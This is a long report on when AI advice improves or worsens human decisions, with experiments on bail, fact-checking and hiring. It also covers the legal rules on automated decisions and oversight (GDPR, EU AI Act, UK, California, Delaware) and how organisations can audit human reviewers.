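A person who receives AI advice on every case can correct the AI's mistakes, but can also add errors by overruling it when it is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applications, an officer who followed half of the conflicting advice at random made 50 more errors than the AI adviser alone.

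### Does a person with advice do best?

In most experiments, either people alone or the AI alone did at least as well as people with AI advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and others of 53 articles that compared all three. People with an algorithm's help did best in only 16. It also cites a 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly from decision tasks.

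Advice can help people even when the pair does worse than the AI alone, as when a doctor improves from 70% to 80% with advice from an AI that scores 85%. The results also depend on how the advice is designed. McLaughlin and Spiess had people make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. The best one was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People who used it achieved complementarity, doing better than both unaided people and any of the algorithms alone.

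Evidence from bail decisions counts against relying on people's overrides. Almog reports that in a 2024 study by Victoria Angelova and others, 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and infers that nearly every judge could have made better decisions by always following it. Such comparisons are difficult because researchers see misconduct only among released defendants and have to estimate what the others would have done. A judge may also have aims that the algorithm ignores, such as keeping a parent at home with young children. Still, the result suggests that adding a human check can make decisions worse. Since a minority of judges did not do worse, an employer could measure whether each employee's overrides improve decisions and give more discretion to those whose overrides do.

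Advice worked better in child protection. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills in which workers decided whether to send an investigator to a reported family. The workers knew that the algorithm had used only the family's background, and that they alone had the details of the call. They had also been trained to understand where they had an advantage over the algorithm, and their managers encouraged them to consult it in team meetings. The study found gains from combining the workers' judgement with the algorithm's advice, although it is unclear how much each of these conditions contributed.

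### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Agarwal and colleagues developed a way to find a good division of cases without testing every possible division. In 2024 they asked Americans recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

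In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. The researchers then estimated how often people were right at each probability. They call this curve a "sufficient statistic" because it is all they need to know about people's behaviour to compare the arrangements. It already reflects any overconfidence or loss of effort, so they don't have to measure those separately. At each probability, the designer compares people's accuracy with the AI's and gives the case to whichever is more accurate.

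| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the AI's probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was outside that range. In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Statements classified correctly |
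|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| Person with advice on every statement | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest with advice | 74.9% |

Results were best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain cases added only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was small because a probability near 50% gives a person very little information. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they judged all of them with advice. When the AI decided the confident cases, the average over all statements fell to 20 seconds with advice on the rest and 16 seconds without it.

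People did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement. Statements they reported as definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by only 0.1 points. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so an employer would need to measure how its own staff use AI advice.

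The method assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, regardless of how it is worded or which other cases they receive. This assumption is unlikely to hold when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. It held well enough here for the first-stage curve to predict the accuracy of every arrangement to within 1.6 percentage points.

Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the effect of a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, and people with advice on every statement would be right 83.0% of the time. The best division of statements between the AI and people would leave people to decide 13.9% of them and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points better than the AI alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The model's true accuracy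 is probably higher, since 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

Dividing cases in this way works only if the AI's confidence shows where it is right, and an employer cannot assume that it does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed alongside AI agents. The mixed teams beat both people and AI playing alone, but when a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was little better than chance as a guide to which was right. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) tested simple rules that release an answer once an automated checker has repeatedly scored it highly. The rules either let through more than the permitted 5% of errors or automated at most 1.3% of tasks. In Cho and Sun's method, experts first grade a sample of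 answers, and the grades determine how high a score an answer needs to skip review.

### When advice loses to full automation

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a mathematical explanation of why good advice can make decisions worse. They divide its effect into two parts:

effect of advice = value of the AI's additional information − loss from using the advice badly

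The first part is only what the AI adds to what the person already knows. In the model, the loss comes from people counting shared evidence twice, as the loan officer did by treating the AI's reading of a payslip as new information. The more evidence the person and the AI share, the less the advice adds and the more harm double counting does.

In an invented example, a person is right 80% of the time alone and an AI 84%.

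| Evidence they share | Accuracy if the person used the advice perfectly | Loss from using it badly | Accuracy with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 92% | 4 points | 88% |
| Some | 87% | 5 points | 82% |
| Most | 85% | 6 points | 79% |

When the person and the AI share little evidence, the person with advice does better than either would alone. When they share some, the advice helps the person, but the AI alone would do better. When they share most of the evidence, the advice makes the person do worse, and the AI alone would do best.

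Amin and colleagues conclude that if people never get better at using AI advice, full automation will eventually outperform people advised by AI as the AI improves, however much evidence the person and the AI share. But people may get better at using the advice. The child-protection workers knew which information the algorithm lacked, which should have made double counting easier to avoid.

### Why people misjudge where an adviser is reliable

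Managers may divide work badly if they give an AI whichever cases seem easy. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and did no worse on the problems people found hard. Yet participants asked to predict its results expected it to do worse on those problems. Participants also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

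Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems from two sets to either a person or the AI and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of one set and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best division was to give people the first set and the AI the second. After 60 rounds, only 55% of participants chose this division when the AI had a name and a human-like manner, and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented the AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% chose the best division and 15% gave the AI everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

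The same assumption can lead people to abandon a good adviser. If a parent asks a chatbot which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about baby food, but the baby food answer seems much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents either the more reasonable or the stranger kind of error, using real errors by a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the more reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones.

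A finance manager might similarly drop a good fraud detector after it misreads an obvious date, or trust a chatbot with every tax question because it solved a hard one. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the experiments are about people's assumptions, which may persist as models improve. An employer should therefore use measured results for each type of case to decide which cases suit AI advice.

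### Measuring reliability when outcomes arrive soon

Forecasting competitions show how an organisation can make such measurements. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks people and AI systems to predict the same events and scores both when the results are known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. The gap was tiny compared with the variation between questions, making the result a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

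A tie does not prove that the two sides are equally good, and it is little evidence of how well any particular bot forecasts. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. A firm that buys a forecasting tool therefore needs results for that specific tool.

The test is informative because both sides make their predictions before anyone knows the answer, and the answer arrives within months. The predictions also don't affect which outcomes people observe, whereas a lender never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Human results need regular updating too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, but its latest predictions from those people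 date from 2024, so it has to extrapolate.

Success at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to the conditional questions managers ask, such as what will happen to revenue if the firm cuts 200 jobs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and that experts thought it still trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Firms that cut jobs are often already losing customers, so low revenue after a layoff does not show that the layoff reduced it.

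### Choosing an arrangement for four decisions

An organisation needs to observe outcomes to measure an adviser's reliability, and quickly enough to correct the adviser in time. An adviser's good record is a reliable guide only for cases like those it has already been tested on. Alexander notes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year despite doing well on other subjects.

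Delegation is safer when the organisation can reverse a mistake. Human involvement is more useful when the person has information the AI lacks. If people disagree about aims, such as whether profit matters more than jobs, even a perfect record of accuracy cannot settle the disagreement. The table applies these criteria to four typical decisions.

| | Invoice fraud | Hiring | Layoff | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
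| Does the firm observe outcomes? | Mostly, if it also checks some cleared invoices | Only for people it hires | Only for the plan it chooses | Only for the choice it makes |
| How soon? | Days to months | Months to years | Months to years | Years |
| Does the case resemble tested ones? | Usually, until fraudsters change methods | Often, for common jobs | Rarely | Rarely |
| Can it reverse an error? | A delayed payment, yes; a stolen one, often not | Partly | Rarely | Rarely, and at great cost |
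| Does a person know things the AI does not? | Sometimes | Often, after an interview | Often | Often |
| Is the dispute about facts or aims? | Mainly facts | Both | Largely aims | Both |

Checking invoices for fraud suits splitting the work, with the AI clearing ordinary invoices and people investigating suspicious ones. The firm should consider the size of the possible loss as well as the AI's confidence in choosing which invoices to investigate. If an invoice has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is $10 on a $500 invoice and $1,000 on a $50,000 one. If a call to the supplier costs $20 in staff time, only the second invoice is worth checking. The firm would also need to check a random sample of cleared invoices, in case fraudsters have found a method the AI misses.

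In hiring, AI advice is most suitable for assessing skills that the firm can test directly, such as writing working code. Its predictions of who will succeed in the job deserve less trust, unless the firm tests these predictions by hiring a few applicants the AI would reject. A recruiter who knows what the AI has not assessed can focus on that in the interview. The law may limit how far the firm can automate rejections.

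Layoff decisions are poorly suited to delegation, but a firm can still use AI for parts of them. An AI adviser could forecast how long the firm's cash would last under several plans, and the finance department could check the arithmetic. Using AI to rank employees for dismissal is much riskier. A ranking that gives more weight to last year's sales than to 20 years of service looks like a measurement of performance, but it depends on a judgement about what is fair. It may also omit facts that managers know, such as that an employee's sales fell because they were training three new colleagues.

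Most firms make too few mergers to test an AI's advice on whether to merge. They can test its forecasts on smaller questions, such as whether a regulator will approve a deal by June or whether the target company will keep its largest customer for another year. If a firm asked both its staff and an AI to forecast the answers to many such questions, across all its projects, it could compare their records within a year or two. That would help the board decide whose estimates to trust, but it would not show whether a merger was wise. The board would still have to decide how much risk to accept and whose interests to put first.

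### How much to delegate

One argument for wider delegation is that people often have no measured record either. Few directors have overseen enough mergers to show that they choose them well, so a lack of evidence about AI does not show that the directors would do better. Where researchers can compare the two, as in the bail study, human discretion has often made results worse. A firm that insists on human review until the AI is nearly perfect may make many avoidable mistakes in the meantime.

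People can be held accountable for value judgements, which is a reason to leave those judgements to them even if they are no more accurate than an AI. If directors close a factory to raise profits, shareholders can remove them and employees can demand reasons and bargain over the terms. An AI's recommendation to close the factory also depends on how profits are weighed against jobs, but a vendor may have set that balance without anyone at the firm discussing it.

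These arguments are compatible where a firm can separate facts from aims. Suppose closing one factory would save $10 million a year and eliminate 300 jobs, while closing another would save $8 million a year and eliminate 100. An AI with a good record might estimate these figures better than the directors could. Closing the first factory instead of the second would save another $2 million a year but eliminate 200 more jobs, which is $10,000 a year for each extra job lost. The directors have to decide whether that saving justifies the extra job losses, and they can be asked to defend their decision.

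## What law and corporate duties require

Many legal protections apply only when software makes a decision without human involvement. If a bank's computer refuses a loan on its own, an applicant in the European Union can usually ask for a person to reconsider. If a loan officer confirms the refusal with one click, the bank may argue that a person decided, so the protection doesn't apply. Courts and lawmakers therefore have to settle how much a person must do before a decision counts as the person's own. They have given different answers, and some of the newest rules had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

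### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), considers what counts as such a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

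The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender generally could not because it would not have the details.

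Article 22 therefore prohibits such scores unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. The person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. They can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that the explanation must be intelligible and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

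It is unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result rested on a factual finding about how banks behaved. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score, while another looks at their files and lends to 40% of them. The same SCHUFA score could be an automated decision at the first bank and only advice at the second.

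The test also does not depend on whether the score is right. Always following an accurate adviser can be a loan officer's best policy, but doing so makes the advice a decision in law. As advisers improve and people follow them more often, Article 22 could cover more of them.

The SCHUFA judgment concerns credit agencies. It could plausibly also apply to a hiring vendor whose rankings recruiters nearly always follow, but this is unsettled. When one company both runs the software and makes the decision, the question is whether its employee played a real part. In guidelines adopted before SCHUFA, EU data protection regulators said that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

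### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI advisers even when a person takes the final decision. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which, according to The National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. A chatbot that helps a board assess a merger would not normally count as high-risk.

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names and links in particular to systems that give recommendations.

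The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers must tell applicants when one is helping to decide their case.

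Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the EU AI Act for placing the duty about automation bias on providers alone, although deployers control workload, training and the working environment. For example, a provider can add an override button, but the employer deploying the system decides whether staff have time to use it. The Act requires deployers to give their staff "necessary support". This could include enough time, but the Act does not say so.

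Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will only display a notice about automation bias. On-screen reminders to verify made no significant difference in Skitka's flight task, which supports this concern. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty should require measures that actually reduce the bias. But a provider could go too far and make staff reject good advice, a danger the Act does not mention. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach, because one wrong decision does not establish a bias and the right answer is often unknown.

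The Act requires a second person's check only for certain remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Skitka found that two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone, but the members of each crew worked together. Separate checks may produce fewer errors if neither person sees the other's answer.

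### What applies in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's reasons included delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management.

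Some products may be exempt for much longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could then keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Vendors and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

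Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, or "AI literacy". They need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level, according to the wording adopted in July and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An employer can meet this duty without making oversight effective, as the trained physicians in the Pakistan trial showed.

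### British and American rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The provisions, which took effect in February 2026, also relaxed restrictions on automated decisions. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An employer that is unsure whether its recruiters' approval counts as meaningful involvement could offer these safeguards anyway.

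California's privacy regulator has written a more concrete test for human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who could open the interview transcript but relies only on the score might fail the second condition. Covered businesses must give people notice and information about the technology and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules took effect in January 2026, with a compliance deadline of 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such technology.

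Separate California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, also cover software that merely helps a person decide. They apply the state's discrimination law to this software and require employers to keep the related records for four years.

Colorado's 2024 AI law was similarly broad, covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people. It required those using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to offer an appeal with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and state policymakers worked on a narrower replacement during 2026, so the 2024 text may not reflect an employer's current duties. A presidential order of December 2025 added to the uncertainty by directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

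| Rule | When it can cover advice to a person | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | When the decision-maker draws strongly on an outside agency's score | In force |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | When the system is high-risk, even if a person decides | From December 2027 for hiring and credit |
| UK: 2025 data law | When the person's involvement is not meaningful | In force since February 2026 |
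| California: privacy rules | When the person fails any part of the three-part test | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| Colorado: 2024 AI law | When the system is a substantial factor | Postponed to June 2026, with a replacement under discussion |

Older discrimination laws can apply whether or not a person made the final decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability when more than 100 employers rejected him. Workday argued that its customers control hiring. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because it allegedly took over part of their traditional job of screening applicants. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together.

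Those rulings did not find that the software discriminated or that Workday was liable. They come from one trial court, so whether vendors can be liable as agents remains unsettled in American law. Like SCHUFA, however, they show that a vendor cannot count on avoiding responsibility by leaving the final step to its customer.

### When directors rely on an AI adviser

These rules mainly protect the people a decision affects. When a board uses AI advice to choose a strategy, company law matters more. Delaware's is especially important because many large American companies are incorporated there. Its courts generally do not second-guess a business decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. Directors lose this protection for being poorly informed only if they were grossly negligent.

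Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on information from officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on information from "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

An AI adviser may not count as a "person", though the question is unsettled. The word covers an investment bank or a law firm, but applying it to software would stretch its ordinary legal meaning. A director might instead argue that an AI-written report in the company's files is a company record. A court could well resist that argument, because it would let a company make any unchecked text a protected source just by saving it.

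Directors are in a stronger legal position if a qualified person checks the AI's work and presents it to them. Suppose a finance director uses AI to forecast cash flow, tests the assumptions and takes responsibility for the result. The board can then rely on the finance director as an officer of the company. It could hardly claim to rely in good faith if it knew the finance director had pasted in an answer without reading it.

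Even relying on a human expert does not fully protect directors. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a case about a Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed several ways shareholders can defeat a defence of reliance. They can show, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, that they were at fault for choosing the expert carelessly, or that they missed something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised. If a court applied the same approach to AI, it might ask whether anyone had tested the system on similar questions before the board used it.

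In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for making an uninformed decision to sell the company, although the price was well above the market price of its shares. The directors had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. They had no study of the company's value and had not read the merger agreement. A board that approved a merger after reading only a chatbot's summary could face a similar claim.

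Such a claim would seldom cost directors their own money. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith, and large companies commonly do so. Courts can still block a transaction, and shareholders can vote directors out.

To make an informed judgement, directors would need to know what the AI was asked, which documents it received and what it advised when someone put the opposite case to it. They would also need time to discuss the alternatives and any evidence against the recommendation. Minutes that record this discussion would be better evidence of care than a copy of the AI's answer. As AI forecasts improve, shareholders may argue that a board was careless not to consult an AI, but Delaware law does not generally require boards to do so.

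### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

Most of these laws assume that a suitable person can correct a faulty system. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), an analysis of 41 policy documents. Green argues that people often cannot perform the oversight policies assign to them, because they accept wrong advice and override correct advice. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the employee who was supposed to catch the errors.

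On this view, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule. A government might reject a crude formula for sorting unemployed people if nobody could correct it, but adopt it if clerks could change its results. In Poland, clerks had that power but rarely used it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

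One reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four:

- the power to change the system's effects
- enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it
- enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out
- intentions that fit the role

A reviewer with an override button fails the first condition if the organisation ignores them when they press it. A reviewer whose work is so dull that anyone's attention would wander fails the third. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. These conditions help distinguish a careless reviewer from one who serves as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame without the power or knowledge that would make it fair.

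Whether people who oversee an AI have suitable motives depends partly on how their employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops recorded people's experience of the task, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors.

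Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, go further by spreading oversight across an organisation. In their example, an AI looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews its findings on each patient, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance. This arrangement could catch errors that reviewers can't see in a single case, such as the racial bias in the hiring experiment. Gaube and colleagues also treat time and resources as part of oversight, and judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

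These replies answer the claim that oversight must fail, but they don't refute Green. They are mainly frameworks, and none tests whether workplaces that meet its conditions catch more errors than those that don't. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that poor arrangements create an illusion of control. Their measure of success also fits Green's demand that an organisation find out whether its reviewers reduce harm before relying on them as a safeguard.

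### What an organisation can record and audit

An organisation can collect much of this evidence from its own decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an auditable chain from the source data to the recommendation, the decision and its effect. For an AI adviser, the chain should also include what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice.

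| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's first judgement, on a random sample of cases | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| The evidence opened and the time spent | Whether the reviewer could have checked the advice |
| The final decision and the reasons, for acceptances as well as overrides | Whether staff have to defend only disagreement |
| The later outcome, where anyone can observe it | Whether following or overriding the advice was right |
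| The software version and any change to its settings | When a fault began and which cases it affected |
| Staff targets, bonuses and discipline | Whether staff could refuse a recommendation without being punished |

The last of these is easy to leave out of a technical audit, but it can matter most in court. The judge in the nH Predict case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over such documents. The prospect of disclosure may tempt companies to record less, but a company with no records will find it hard to show that its reviewers exercised real judgement.

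The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for many audits. If an employer deletes a recommendation after six months and assesses the new employee after twelve, it can't compare the recommendation with the assessment. But the GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data. An employer therefore needs to decide in advance which records to keep for an audit, and delete or anonymise the rest.

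Someone also needs the power to withdraw the adviser, and a rule for when to use it. Suppose a lender expects its software to wrongly reject about 1% of applicants. Each quarter, reviewers who have not seen the software's recommendations judge 400 randomly chosen applications, and the lender suspends the software if it wrongly rejected 12 or more. If the true rate is still 1%, an audit will lead to suspension only about once in a thousand times. If the rate has risen to 5%, it will do so about 98% of the time. These figures assume the reviewers are right, so the lender should have a second group judge some of the same applications.

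The person with this power should not have a bonus that depends on the software's success, and should be able to act without persuading the manager who bought it. The lender must also be able to assess applications without the software. If its loan officers have not assessed one unaided for two years, suspending the software may produce worse decisions than leaving it on. Regular practice on cases without advice would keep the lender able to withdraw the software, and those cases could also supply the first judgements that the audit needs.
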